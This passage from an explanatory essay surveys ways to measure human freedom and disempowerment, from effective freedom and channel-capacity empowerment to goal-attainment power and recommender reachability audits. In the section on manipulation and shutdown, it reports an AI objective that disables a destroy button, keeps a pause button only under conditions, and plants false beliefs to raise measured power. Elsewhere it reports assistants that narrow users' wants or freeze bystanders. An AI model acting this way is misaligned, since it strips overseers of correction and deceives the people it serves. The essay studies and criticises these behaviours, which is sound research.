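Foster also shows that counting and indirect utility are extreme cases of one method. If the analyst knows exactly what a person will want, effective freedom reduces to the value of the best option, which is indirect utility. If the person might come to have any preference, one set ranks above another only when it contains everything in the other and more. Foster settles the remaining cases by counting the options that a set can match under every preference, which gives the cardinality rule. Which of the two rules is closer to the truth depends on how much the analyst knows about what the person will want.

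Effective freedom also assumes that people learn what they want before they have to choose. Someone who must sign a year's contract before finding out needs a stricter test. Amartya Sen proposed one that requires a single option in one set to be at least as good as everything in the other set under every preference. The film fan's two extreme films fail this test because neither is good on both kinds of night.

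The main difficulty with effective freedom is deciding which preferences to include. If a company predicted a patient's wants from past bookings, it would list only what the patient already does, and the lost clinics would look worthless. If an analyst includes every conceivable want, the method can hardly rank anything. To detect disempowerment, it is reasonable to include at least the wants people had before their options disappeared, so that the method still records a loss for a patient who has stopped thinking about their old doctor. The same choice arises for goal-attainment power, which counts reachable goals, and for capability sets, the ranges of lives open to people, which Foster hoped to help measure.

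### How people rank freedom and welfare

Most of this literature relies on its authors' intuitions, but *Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 4,902 people in 10 countries, including Brazil, China, Turkey and the United States. Participants read about two identical men who each need low-risk surgery and four days' recovery in hospital. The men's insurance plans offer different hospitals, each with percentage ratings for staff and comfort. In each of 15 comparisons, participants said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which plan was better overall.

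These questions can reveal whether someone values freedom for itself. Suppose a participant says that plan A gives more freedom and that plan B's best hospital is at least as good as A's. If they still call A the better plan, they appear to value the extra freedom itself, because it doesn't give them a better hospital. Over 80 per cent of participants did this at least once, and they did it in 48 per cent of the cases where it was possible.

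The 48 per cent figure is more informative, because the average participant had about seven chances and some answers were careless. About 58 per cent did it at least three times, which is harder to explain by carelessness. A stronger form of the attitude was less common. Participants preferred the freer plan 27 per cent of the time when they thought its best hospital was worse.

Participants might also have assumed that a plan with more hospitals would include one closer to home. Ferreira and colleagues reply that nobody would want a hospital with ratings of 20 and 30 per cent just because it was nearby. They point out that people who thought such a hospital added freedom without improving the best option still preferred the plan that included it about half the time. The reply is persuasive for that comparison, but participants were judging other people's plans with nothing at stake. They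 might give up less for extra options in their own plans.

The researchers also matched each person's answers to the closest of 23 ranking rules. For freedom, 68 per cent of people fitted rules that rely mainly on counting, and only 3 per cent fitted rules based on preferences a person might have, the family that includes effective freedom. For overall welfare, 37 per cent fitted rules that rely mainly on the best option, 16 per cent fitted counting rules, and another 16 per cent fitted rules based on possible preferences.

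| Comparison | Said the larger plan gave more freedom | Said the larger plan was better overall |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a hospital similar to those in the plan | 73% | 52% |
| Adding a less similar hospital | 75% | 60% |
| Adding a very bad hospital | 55% | 25% |
| Three mediocre hospitals against one much better | 69% | 16% |

Variety hardly affected judgments of freedom, but this was a mild test because the less similar hospital differed only in having somewhat less comfort and better staff. Participants agreed with the no-choice axiom less often than Cote's confidence in it would suggest. When each man had one hospital and one hospital was clearly better, only 55 to 57 per cent of participants said the men were equally free.

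The survey shows that many people distinguish between having more freedom and having a better plan, although it cannot settle what freedom is. Asking people to rate a plan is therefore a poor substitute for asking them about freedom. The survey also suggests that a company could persuade many customers they have more freedom by adding options nobody would want.

### Whether people can have too many options

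Removing options might help people if having too many makes them unhappy. The best-known evidence that it does comes from two studies that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. In one, shoppers were more likely to stop at a tasting table with 24 jams than at one with 6, but only 3 per cent of those who stopped at the larger table bought a jam, against 30 per cent at the smaller one. In the other, a laboratory study, people who chose from 30 chocolates were less satisfied with their choice than people who chose from 6.

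Later studies of choice overload had mixed results. A repeat of the jam study in a German supermarket found no overload. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 experimental conditions with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of 0.02 standard deviations, which is close to zero. But the effect varied widely. People who knew the products or already had clear preferences did better with more options, and published studies were more likely than unpublished ones to report overload.

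Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 observations covering 7,202 people and found more choice overload when the options are complex, the decision is difficult, people are unsure what they want, or they mainly want to save effort. The overall effect was significant once they accounted for these conditions. McShane and Böckenholt (2017), in *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload*, found that the size of the effect also varies substantially with the outcome researchers measure. Sometimes people have too few options. In experiments on charitable giving, Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025), in *Let Me Think About It*, found that offering more charities improved both donations and donors' experience.

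Overload therefore seems real under some conditions, and choosing a clinic may often meet them, because clinics are hard to compare and a sick person wants to finish searching. A shortlist of 3 could well explain why the patient's rating rose from 7 to 9. But that doesn't justify blocking access to the other clinics, because an assistant could show 3 and still let the patient book any of the 12. A list of 12 is also not especially long compared with the menus in the 2010 meta-analysis, where the large ones averaged 34 options and the small ones 7.

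People may also fail to notice when a long list of options shrinks. According to the Academy of Marketing Science's *What Drives Perceived Variety*, shoppers easily notice an increase from 5 products to 10 but not one from 150 to 160. If the same is true of decreases, a service with a large catalogue could steadily remove options without its users noticing. An analyst would need the old catalogue to detect the loss.

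### Applying the rules to the 12 clinics

To apply these rules to the patient, an analyst needs to know what each clinic offers. Suppose 8 are family practices, 3 stay open late and 1 treats heart conditions. The assistant shows 3 family practices, including the one the patient likes best today. The 2 clinics that still take direct bookings both stay open late. The patient might later want a family practice, a late appointment or heart care.

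| Clinics counted | Number | Kinds | Includes today's favourite | Possible wants met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that exist | 12 | 3 | yes | 3 of 3 |
| Reachable by any route | 5 | 2 | yes | 2 of 3 |
| Shown by the assistant | 3 | 1 | yes | 1 of 3 |
| Reachable without the assistant | 2 | 1 | no | 1 of 3 |

The top row is also the baseline, so an analyst who counts the clinics that exist will find no loss under any rule. The clinics the patient can still reach include one fewer kind than before and could not meet a future need for heart care. Indirect utility does not fall, because the patient's current favourite is still available. It would fall if the analyst used last year's preferences and last year's favourite was the old doctor, at a practice now closed to the patient.

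The patient's option set is the 5 reachable clinics. Counting only the clinics on the screen would overstate the loss, because the patient can still book 2 others directly.

The rules also disagree about how the 3 clinics on the screen compare with the 2 outside it. The clinics on the screen rank higher by number and by indirect utility, and the two groups tie on the number of kinds. Effective freedom gives no ranking, because a patient who needs a late appointment is better off with the clinics outside the screen.

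A single figure can mislead. If 7 new family practices opened and joined the assistant, the number of reachable clinics would return to 12, but the patient would still have no clinic that treats heart conditions.

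## Measuring how many goals a person can reach

A count of clinics treats each one as either open or closed to the patient, but many options take several steps to reach, and attempts to reach them sometimes fail. For example, a clinic may accept direct bookings but answer the phone only half the time. To account for this, researchers build a model that lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each later state. From the model they can calculate what a person could bring about, without asking what the person wants or how satisfied they are.

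### Empowerment as channel capacity

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of this kind in 2005 and called it empowerment, though it has little to do with Kabeer's use of the word. They borrowed it from communications engineering, where the capacity of a channel is the most information it can carry. Here a person's actions are the signal sent, and the later state of the world is the signal received:

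E = max over p(a) of Σ p(a) p(s′|a) log₂ [p(s′|a) / p(s′)]

In this formula, p(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, p(s′|a) is the probability that a leads to state s′, and p(s′) is the overall probability of s′. The sum is the information, in bits, that the later state provides about the action. Empowerment is the largest value the sum can take over all choices of p(a).

Suppose a person has two buttons, one for a red light and one for a green light. If both always work, someone who sees only the lights can tell which button the person pressed, and empowerment is 1 bit. If both buttons turn on the red light, empowerment is 0 bits. If each button turns on the wrong light one time in ten, it is 0.53 bits.

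When every action works reliably, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes. The patient had log₂ 12 = 3.58 bits and now has log₂ 5 = 2.32, so the measure ranks option sets as the cardinality rule does. Empowerment differs from counting when actions are unreliable. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it by what an agent can later perceive, so effects the person never perceives add nothing.

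People do sometimes feel a loss of empowerment. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites studies in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration. But those people were struggling with their task, whereas the patient's task has become easier.

### POWER and its dependence on a prior

Channel capacity takes no account of goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues included them in a 2021 measure called POWER, which they designed to study whether AI systems would tend to seek power. A reward function assigns a number to each state, according to how good that state is for someone with a particular goal. POWER is the average, over many possible reward functions, of the best value an agent could obtain from its current state. Leaving out adjustments for scale and for reward already received:

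POWER(s) = average over R of V*(s, R)

where V*(s, R) is the most value obtainable from state s under reward function R. This resembles Arrow's proposal to attach probabilities to the preferences a person might have, extended to choices that take many steps.

An analyst who knows nothing about the patient's tastes might draw the value of each clinic at random between 0 and 1. The best of n clinics is then worth n/(n + 1) on average, which is 0.92 for 12 clinics and 0.83 for 5. The patient has lost only about 10 per cent by this measure, because one of the remaining clinics is probably nearly as good as the best of the original 12. This estimate is reasonable for a routine appointment but badly wrong if the patient needs a heart clinic and the only one was among the seven lost. The result depends on the prior, which is the set of probabilities the analyst assigns to different reward functions.

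Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, rejects POWER partly for this reason and starts from a comparison that needs no prior. One position gives at least as much power as another if it makes possible everything the other does. Any measure that never penalises extra possibilities must score the first position at least as high as the second. The patient's 5 clinics are all among the original 12, so no such measure can count the change in clinics as a gain.

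Oberman then defines a person's power as what they can guarantee, whatever an AI adviser tells them. Suppose the patient follows the assistant's advice a fraction ε of the time and otherwise books the clinic they had in mind. If the advice is as bad as possible, they get the clinic they want with probability 1 − ε. When ε rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the probability they can guarantee falls from 80 per cent to 30 per cent, even though no clinic has closed. Oberman compares this to a driver who stops checking an app's directions and a year later can't work out the route alone.

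The guarantee quantifies Pettit's idea that someone can be dominated without any interference. A helpful adviser and a hostile one get the same score if the person relies on them equally, so the guarantee is a good measure of exposure to harm but a poor measure of harm already done. Short trials of an assistant may also miss the danger. In one of Oberman's examples, an adviser rewarded for approval in each round has no incentive to build up reliance in 15-round sessions, but does in 16-round sessions.

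### Goal-attainment power

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) keep POWER's focus on goals but measure how many a person could reach and how reliably. They intend this measure as an objective for AI systems to increase.

They define a goal as a set of states, such as all those in which the patient has an appointment with a heart specialist. The AI does not guess which goal a person actually has. For every goal on a list, it uses a model of human behaviour to estimate how well the person would do if they pursued that goal. The result, C, is a discounted probability:

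- C = 1 if the goal already holds.
- C = 0 if events have ended without it.
- Otherwise, C = γ × the average value of C in the next state.

The discount factor γ is a little below 1, so delays reduce C. With γ = 0.9, a booking that takes two steps and succeeds 80 per cent of the time has C = 0.9² × 0.8 = 0.65. Heitzig and Potham describe C as a hybrid of relative reachability and attainable utility, two ideas from research on the side effects of AI actions.

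A person's individual power I combines the values of C for all the goals on the list:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms, as Pattanaik and Xu did for counting. One axiom is that power over two unrelated parts of life should add up, which leads to the logarithm. Another is that power should increase when some chance of success shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. This preference for reliability requires ζ to be greater than 1. They favour ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. Someone who can bring about any of k outcomes then has log₂ k bits of power, while someone who faces k equally likely outcomes and can't influence them has −log₂ k bits.

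How reliably a person can reach each goal can matter more than how many goals they can choose from. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible outcomes. The second person has four possible goals, but only a 50 per cent chance of reaching whichever one they pursue.

| Measure | Two certain goals | Four coin-toss goals |
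|---|---|---|
| Number of possible outcomes | 2 | 4 |
| Channel capacity | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Sum of C², with ζ = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4 × 0.25 = 1 |
| Goal-attainment power | 1 bit | 0 bits |

These figures ignore discounting and leave out the present state, which the full method counts as a goal already reached. Including it would add 1 to each sum, and the shorter menu would still score higher, with 1.58 bits against 1 for the longer one.

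If every booking succeeds, the measure gives the patient the same 3.58 and 2.32 bits as channel capacity does. If the 2 clinics outside the assistant answer only half the time, the sum is 3 + 2 × 0.25 = 3.5, and power falls to 1.81 bits.

### Adding up people and time

To combine different people's power, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives most weight to those with the least:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

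The sum covers everyone, and a larger ξ protects the least powerful more. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each have a combined score of 2 bits. If one has 6 bits and the other has none, the score is −0.02 bits, although the total is the same. With ξ = 2, if four people have 1 bit of power each, taking away one person's bit outweighs any gain to the other three. The 0-to-1 scale of human agency, by contrast, ignores how influence is distributed.

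The formula for time works in a similar way:

L = −log₂ of the average of (Σ γᵣᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ

Here Pₜ is the combined power at time t, γᵣ discounts the future, and the average is over the ways events might unfold. When η is positive, periods when people have little power weigh heavily, so a brief surge does not easily make up for a later collapse. A larger ρ penalises uncertainty more.

The AI then favours actions that lead to a higher L, but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one. Heitzig and Potham chose this rule because the formula will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and an AI that fully maximised L might sacrifice those aspects.

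### Menus and confirmations for people who make mistakes

Since C depends on what people would actually manage to do, adding options can reduce their power. Suppose a menu has k items, each of which leads to a different goal, and the chooser sometimes picks the wrong one. A standard model of such errors gives the probability of picking the intended item as

C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where a higher β means a more accurate chooser. The best menu maximises k × C^ζ, or equivalently its natural logarithm, ln k + ζβ − ζ ln(e^β + k − 1). Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives 1/k = ζ / (e^β + k − 1), and therefore

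k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about 19 items.

| Items on the menu | Chance of getting the intended item | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits |
| 12 | 65% | 2.32 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits |

This gives a reason to limit menus that does not rely on people's reports of choice overload. But the best menu in this example leaves people with the wrong item nearly half the time, which few patients would accept from a booking service. The best menu size also depends heavily on β, rising from about 6 items at β = 2 to about 54 at β = 4. An AI that underestimated people's competence could therefore justify hiding most of their options. For a patient with β = 3, the formula would not support cutting the list from 12 clinics to 5.

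Mistakes also explain why an AI with this objective would ask for confirmation. Suppose someone wants it to do either A or B, neither of which it can undo, and gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. Heitzig and Potham let the AI require k matching answers, counting the original order, before it acts. If the answers don't all match, the process starts again. With γ = 0.99, the discounted chance that the person gets what they want is 89.1 per cent if the AI obeys at once, 96.4 per cent if it asks for one confirmation, and 95.8 per cent if it asks for two. The AI therefore asks once, because the delay and false alarms from a second request would outweigh the benefit of catching more mistakes.

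Another reason for the AI to wait is that an irreversible action removes the alternatives, so the person can no longer change their mind. But the AI can't wait forever, because if it never carries out the person's orders, they can't reach the goal. An AI that maximised channel capacity would have no reason to ask, since channel capacity doesn't account for human mistakes.

### The remote-control objection

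The hypothetical remote control for the universe, with its unexplained buttons, is a test for all these measures. A smaller remote might have four buttons, each of which brings about a different goal. Its channel capacity is 2 bits whether or not the buttons have labels. Goal-attainment power is also 2 bits if the person knows what each button does. Without labels, the person has to press at random, so each C is 1/4 and the sum of squares is 1/4, which gives −2 bits if the present state is left out. If every label is wrong and the person trusts them, every C is 0.

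A person could regain some power by trying the buttons to learn what they do, provided that a wrong press did no lasting damage. Labels are safer, and Heitzig and Potham (2025) gave the AI an incentive to provide them in an earlier version of their work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. The AI assumes that people plan for the worst action the AI has not ruled out, so it can increase their power by committing in advance to what each button or command will do.

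*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that channel capacity can also favour switches that do nothing useful. In its example, a person has four possible goals and three moves. One assistant gives them a board of seven switches that have no effect on any goal. At each move they can flip one switch or do nothing, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The other assistant guarantees that they can reach any of the four goals. They can choose which goal to reach and when, or do nothing, so there are 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits. An AI maximising channel capacity would therefore provide the useless board.

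The researchers built that example to make channel capacity fail, so they also compared the measures in 50,000 randomly generated situations with no useless switches or wrong labels. The rank correlation between channel capacity and a score that rises with goal-attainment power averaged 0.58 (1 would mean identical rankings). Channel capacity is therefore only a rough guide to whether people can reach their goals, even in favourable conditions.

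### Who chooses the goals and models the people

Goal-attainment power handles the remote control correctly only if the model of human behaviour accounts for the person not knowing what the buttons do. If it assumes they know, the unlabelled remote scores 2 bits. As with the cardinality rule, listing each clinic's morning and afternoon appointments as separate goals would inflate the result, here by one bit. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that people could distort or manipulate the list of goals. They suggest treating every state of the world as a goal, but then the result depends on how finely the model divides up the world.

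They also warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, a form of wishful thinking. This risk seems greatest when the company selling an assistant also supplies the model and goals used to assess it.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a partial check that uses records of what users tried to do and what happened. Let p be the share of sessions in which people got what they were trying to get, and q the share expected by chance. The outcomes then carry at least this many bits of information about people's goals:

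p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

Suppose patients ask for each of the 12 clinics equally often. If they always get the one they asked for, p = 1, q = 1/12 and the result is 3.58 bits. If 7 clinics become unavailable to them and the assistant books those requests elsewhere, p falls to 5/12 and the result falls to 0.59 bits. The analyst must check that p is above q, because an assistant that reliably avoided people's goals would also produce a positive number.

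But patients may stop asking for clinics they can't have. The success rate would then return to 100 per cent, and an analyst who still assumed that patients wanted all 12 clinics equally would again compute 3.58 bits, despite the lost options. The check works only if people keep trying for what they have lost or someone else tests those options for them.

A measure based on possible goals is less affected by changes in what people want, so it can miss harm caused by those changes. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* describes a simulation in which a person repeatedly chooses among four actions with equal long-run rewards. An AI slightly increases the value of whichever action it recommends, by 1/200 of the size of the values' random fluctuations. Over 10,000 steps, the person comes to choose one action almost every time and collects more reward than before. If the other three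 actions remained available, goal-attainment power would stay at 2 bits and would not show that the AI had narrowed what the person wants.

### Manipulation and resistance to shutdown

Even with an accurate model, an AI might raise people's measured power in ways they would object to. Heitzig and Potham concede that the AI might give people false beliefs about one another when the truth would make their goals harder to reach. In a drought, it might tell every household that its neighbours were saving water, so that all would save and none would run out. Under the definition in *Who's in Charge?*, the false belief would itself be disempowering. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the AI predicts.

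The AI might also resist being switched off. In their analysis, it can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. It usually disables the destroy button, since people who rely on its help would permanently lose power if it were destroyed. It usually, but not always, leaves the pause button enabled. In one simulation, a person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. If the risk of destruction is more than negligible, the AI leaves the pause button enabled only when it expects the person to press it less than about one time in 11. By their approximation, that limit would roughly halve if the person lost 20 bits without the AI's help instead of 10.

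This is a serious flaw in a measure meant to detect disempowerment, because the people who depend most on the AI would be least able to stop it. Heitzig and Potham reply that it is unclear whether such behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases human power as the formula measures it. But that assumes the formula is right, and people need an off switch partly in case it is wrong. They also suggest making the AI plan for the possibility that it will break down or become corrupted, which is more promising because it would discourage the AI from making people dependent.

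### Training assistants to empower people

Researchers have begun to train assistants on simpler versions of these measures. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained one that suggests code as a programmer types. They reasoned that when a programmer's next words are easy to predict, writing them gives the programmer little influence over the finished program. They used a language model to estimate how predictable each stretch of code was, then trained the assistant to complete the predictable parts and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make.

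In simulations where another language model played the programmer, the training raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192 per cent compared with a conventionally fine-tuned assistant. In a blinded study, 18 people tried the new assistant and an untrained one whose suggestions were capped at 20 tokens, or short pieces of text, and 78 per cent said they preferred the new assistant. They accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, against 6.2 per cent for the other, and deleted less of what they accepted. Its suggestions were about half as long, so people may have preferred it partly for its brevity. Brevity is unlikely to explain the simulated results, because there the new assistant also beat versions limited to even shorter suggestions.

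These results show that the assistant was useful and people liked it. But preferences and acceptance rates measure satisfaction, and the team did not test whether programmers could build a wider range of programs than before. The training also used only a rough estimate of an upper limit on empowerment over a single step. It is therefore still a hypothesis that the assistant empowers programmers.

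An assistant that empowers its user may disempower someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in simulated 5-by-5 grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes out of the way. They trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. Each row of the table shows how often, in 100 generated layouts, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under an assistant that acted at random.

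| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stopped on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Others left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them would not help the user. The goal-inferring assistants also froze bystanders who came near the user, probably because they treated the bystander's movements as interference. The assistants trained on empowerment had less reason to freeze bystanders, since they accounted for the bystander moving at random.

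The percentages are a poor guide to real life, where people can complain, adapt or walk around an obstacle. The comparison with a random assistant also doesn't show how the bystander would have done with no assistant. But the assistants' objectives clearly mattered, because both kinds of training used the same layouts.

Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. Users earned less reward as a result. Booking assistants could create the same conflict if they reserved the earliest appointments for their own users. A measure that covered only those users would show a gain, even though patients who booked by phone would have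 fewer appointments to choose from.

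## What users of recommender systems can reach

The booking assistant shows the patient 3 clinics. The patient may be able to bring up others by asking, for example, for a late appointment. If no request changes the list, the patient can find only those 3 through the assistant. Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts, films or products that people see, raise the same issue with much larger catalogues. Two people may see identical feeds even though one could change theirs with a few taps and the other could not change it at all.

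Reachability measures that difference. It is whether some action the user is allowed to take leads to a given outcome, here a particular recommendation, or the probability that it does.

### Films that no ratings can bring up

*Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) brought the idea into recommender research by examining systems that predict ratings. These systems describe each film and each user with a short list of numbers. To predict how much a user will like a film, they multiply the matching numbers and add up the results, then recommend the unseen films with the highest scores. In the paper's model, users can change ratings they have already given or rate the films the system has just recommended. A user can reach a film if some choice of these ratings would make the system recommend it.

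Suppose each list has two numbers, one for action and one for romance. A thriller is (4, 0), a love story is (0, 4) and a romantic thriller is (2, 2). For a user with tastes (3, 1), the films score 12, 4 and 8. The romantic thriller's score is always halfway between the other two, so it can tie for first place but never win outright. A service that recommends one film at a time will therefore pass over it, even for people who would love the mixture. Dean and colleagues proved that, in general, the system can put a film first for somebody only if the film's numbers are not a weighted average of other films' numbers.

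Such averages are rarer when a model describes each film with more numbers. The audit covered models trained on about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films from the MovieLens website. About 60 per cent of the films were available to at least one possible user with a history of under 100 films when the model used 16 numbers per film, and about 99 per cent were when it used 256 or 512. The 60 per cent figure is a lower bound, because some reachable films fail the quick test used in the audit. The films that failed tended to be less popular, and if the system never recommends them, they will collect few new ratings and may stay out of reach.

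But a film that one user can reach may still be out of reach for another. A user needs to have rated at least 512 suitably varied films to have full control over a model with 512 numbers per film. People with short rating histories could reach more films under the small models, and so could people who could rate only five new films. The latter could reach slightly more when those five were chosen at random than when they were the films the system predicted they would like most.

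### The highest probability a user can achieve

Many recommenders include some randomness, so a film is seldom simply in or out of reach. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, replaced the yes-or-no test with the highest probability that a user could achieve:

ρ*(u, i) = max over allowed actions a of P(the system recommends item i to user u after a)

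They studied systems that turn scores into probabilities with the formula

P(i) = e^(βsᵢ) / Σ e^(βsⱼ)

where sᵢ is the item's score and a higher β means less randomness.

For example, a service has three films left to recommend to a user, who can change only their rating of one documentary they have already seen. They originally gave it 3 stars. If the rating is r stars, the scores are 5.5 − 0.5r for a thriller, 3 for a comedy and r − 1 for another documentary. In this example, β is 1.

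| Film | Probability now | Highest probability the user can achieve | Rating that achieves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 67% | 88% | 1 star |
| Comedy | 24% | 27% | 4 stars |
| Documentary | 9% | 58% | 5 stars |

The user can multiply the chance of getting the documentary by 6.4 but can hardly affect the chance of getting the comedy, even though a count of what the service shows would suggest that comedy is easier to get. Curmei and colleagues call this ratio the lift and treat it as a measure of the user's influence. The lift separates influence from luck, because a service that picked films at random would give each one a 33 per cent chance but a lift of only 1.

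Two averages summarise these probabilities. Discovery describes a user, and availability describes an item:

D(u) = share of the possible items for which ρ*(u, i) exceeds a threshold

A(i) = average of ρ*(u, i) over the users who could receive item i

A natural threshold is the probability under random choice, here one third. Only the thriller exceeds it now, but the user could also raise the documentary above it, so the user's discovery score is 2/3. If a second user could raise the documentary's chance to at most 10 per cent, its availability across the two users would be 34 per cent.

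Both scores can be calculated without predicting what users will do. The maximum probability requires only the list of allowed actions and the system's response to each, whereas the average would also require data on how often people give each rating. Curmei and colleagues can therefore treat a low score as strong evidence that the system's design restricts users, since even a user who made the best possible choices could not do better. The measure is based on the best a user could do, unlike Oberman's guarantee, which is based on the worst an adviser could do. A high score is thus only weak evidence of freedom, because actual users may not make the best choices.

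The team used the measure to audit two kinds of recommender on film ratings. The first works like the one in the thriller example, and the second scores a film by a user's ratings of similar films. By default, both were more likely to recommend films that users rated highly, with rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.95. When users acted strategically, the correlation fell to 0.57 in the first system but was still 0.94 in the second. Users of the second system could do almost nothing about its bias towards popular films, and a record of past recommendations would not have revealed this difference.

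These calculations cover one round of ratings. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) extends them with two measures, one for what a user could reach over several future rounds and another for what they could have reached by rating past items differently.

### Reachability without a loss of accuracy

Curmei and colleagues proved that making every film reachable need not worsen a company's predictions, at least for models of the first kind. Their method adds one number to each film's list, chosen so that all the films' lists have the same geometric length (the square root of the sum of the squares). It also adds a 0 to each user's list.

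In the earlier example, the thriller becomes (4, 0, 0), the love story (0, 4, 0) and the romantic thriller (2, 2, 2.83). Every prediction stays the same, because the new numbers are all multiplied by 0. But the romantic thriller is no longer halfway between the other two. If new ratings move a user's tastes to (1, 1, 1), the scores are 4, 4 and 6.83, and the romantic thriller comes first.

The proof requires the user to rate enough varied films and assumes that ratings can take any value, whereas most services stop at five stars. It also guarantees accuracy only for the predictions made before the user acts. In practice, then, a service might still lose some accuracy by making every film reachable. But the proof does show that a company cannot justify an unreachable film merely by pointing to the accuracy of its current predictions.

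### Simulated users and five recommenders

Audits like these need access to the model. An outsider can instead create accounts, try to steer the recommendations and record the results. *Can We Steer the Black-Box?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this kind called CtrlBench-Rec. Its users are AI agents, each with an invented personality and a history of four to six items. Each agent sees a list of recommendations, marks some as liked and receives a new list. It tries to find as many items as possible from a target set, such as all the films in a genre.

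The team started with 100 agents, had similar ones share information, and merged them until about 26 remained. It then compared the merged agents with agents that clicked at random. The table shows coverage, the share of target films that at least one agent in the group found within 20 rounds.

| Recommender | 26 random agents | 26 merged agents | 100 random agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARM | 2.9% | 3.7% | 7.5% |
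| SASRec | 6.6% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| TwHIN-BERT | 7.2% | 12.1% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 10.1% | 13.9% | 20.1% |
| BGE | 23.4% | 27.4% | 43.3% |

The choice of recommender mattered more than the agents' skill. BGE matches items by the meaning of their descriptions, while NARM learns from sequences of past choices. The same method found about seven times as many target films with BGE as with NARM. A larger group of random clickers found more than the merged agents on every recommender, so coverage depends partly on the number of accounts.

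With 200 rounds, the merged agents' coverage levelled off at about 55 per cent. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the system could not reliably retrieve nearly half of the targets. This is plausible, but the test can't prove it, because a better-chosen sequence of likes might have found more. The figure also combines what all the agents found, and an ordinary user would probably find far fewer targets alone.

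Film noir was among the hardest genres to find. After 20 rounds, the agents had found 6.8 per cent of its films, or about 3 of 44. The team attributes this to the genre's rarity, but coverage of romance, a much larger genre, was even lower at 6.4 per cent, or about 30 of 471 films. Percentages tend to look low for large genres when each agent has only 20 rounds. A separate 40-round test provides stronger evidence on film noir. In that test, agents instructed to favour obscure films did only slightly better than random ones.

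All five recommenders are research models that the team ran on public data. Live platforms use more signals and let people search or follow accounts, so the 55 per cent figure doesn't apply to them.

### Whether "Not Interested" works

On live platforms, people more often want to get rid of content than to find it. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested how well TikTok lets users remove what they don't want. They built accounts that watched every video on one topic, then copied each account's history to new accounts, so that accounts with the same past could then behave differently.

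In a first test, accounts that kept watching cooking videos got a feed in which 30.5 per cent of videos were about cooking. The share was 16 per cent for accounts that skipped those videos and 4.75 per cent for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no such history. So the button works, at least for a user who presses it on every cooking video among 200. TikTok puts it in the Share menu or behind a long press on the video, where many people may never find it.

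The effect did not always last. Kaplan and colleagues ran 15 longer experiments on cooking, fitness and sports betting, in which some accounts started watching the topic again after a period of rejecting it. The topic returned in 11 of 15 runs for accounts that had only skipped the videos, and in 5 of 15 for those that had used the button. The researchers call this a relapse. Someone who has changed their mind about cooking would want the feed to respond, but someone trying to give up betting might not want one weak evening to undo 200 refusals. TikTok receives the same signal from both people, and they have no obvious way to indicate which response they want.

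Studies of YouTube's equivalent button, "Not interested", seem to conflict. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) also used automated accounts and found that the button removed 88 per cent of unwanted recommendations from the home page on average. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) studied more than 20,000 volunteers and found that it prevented only 11 per cent of unwanted recommendations.

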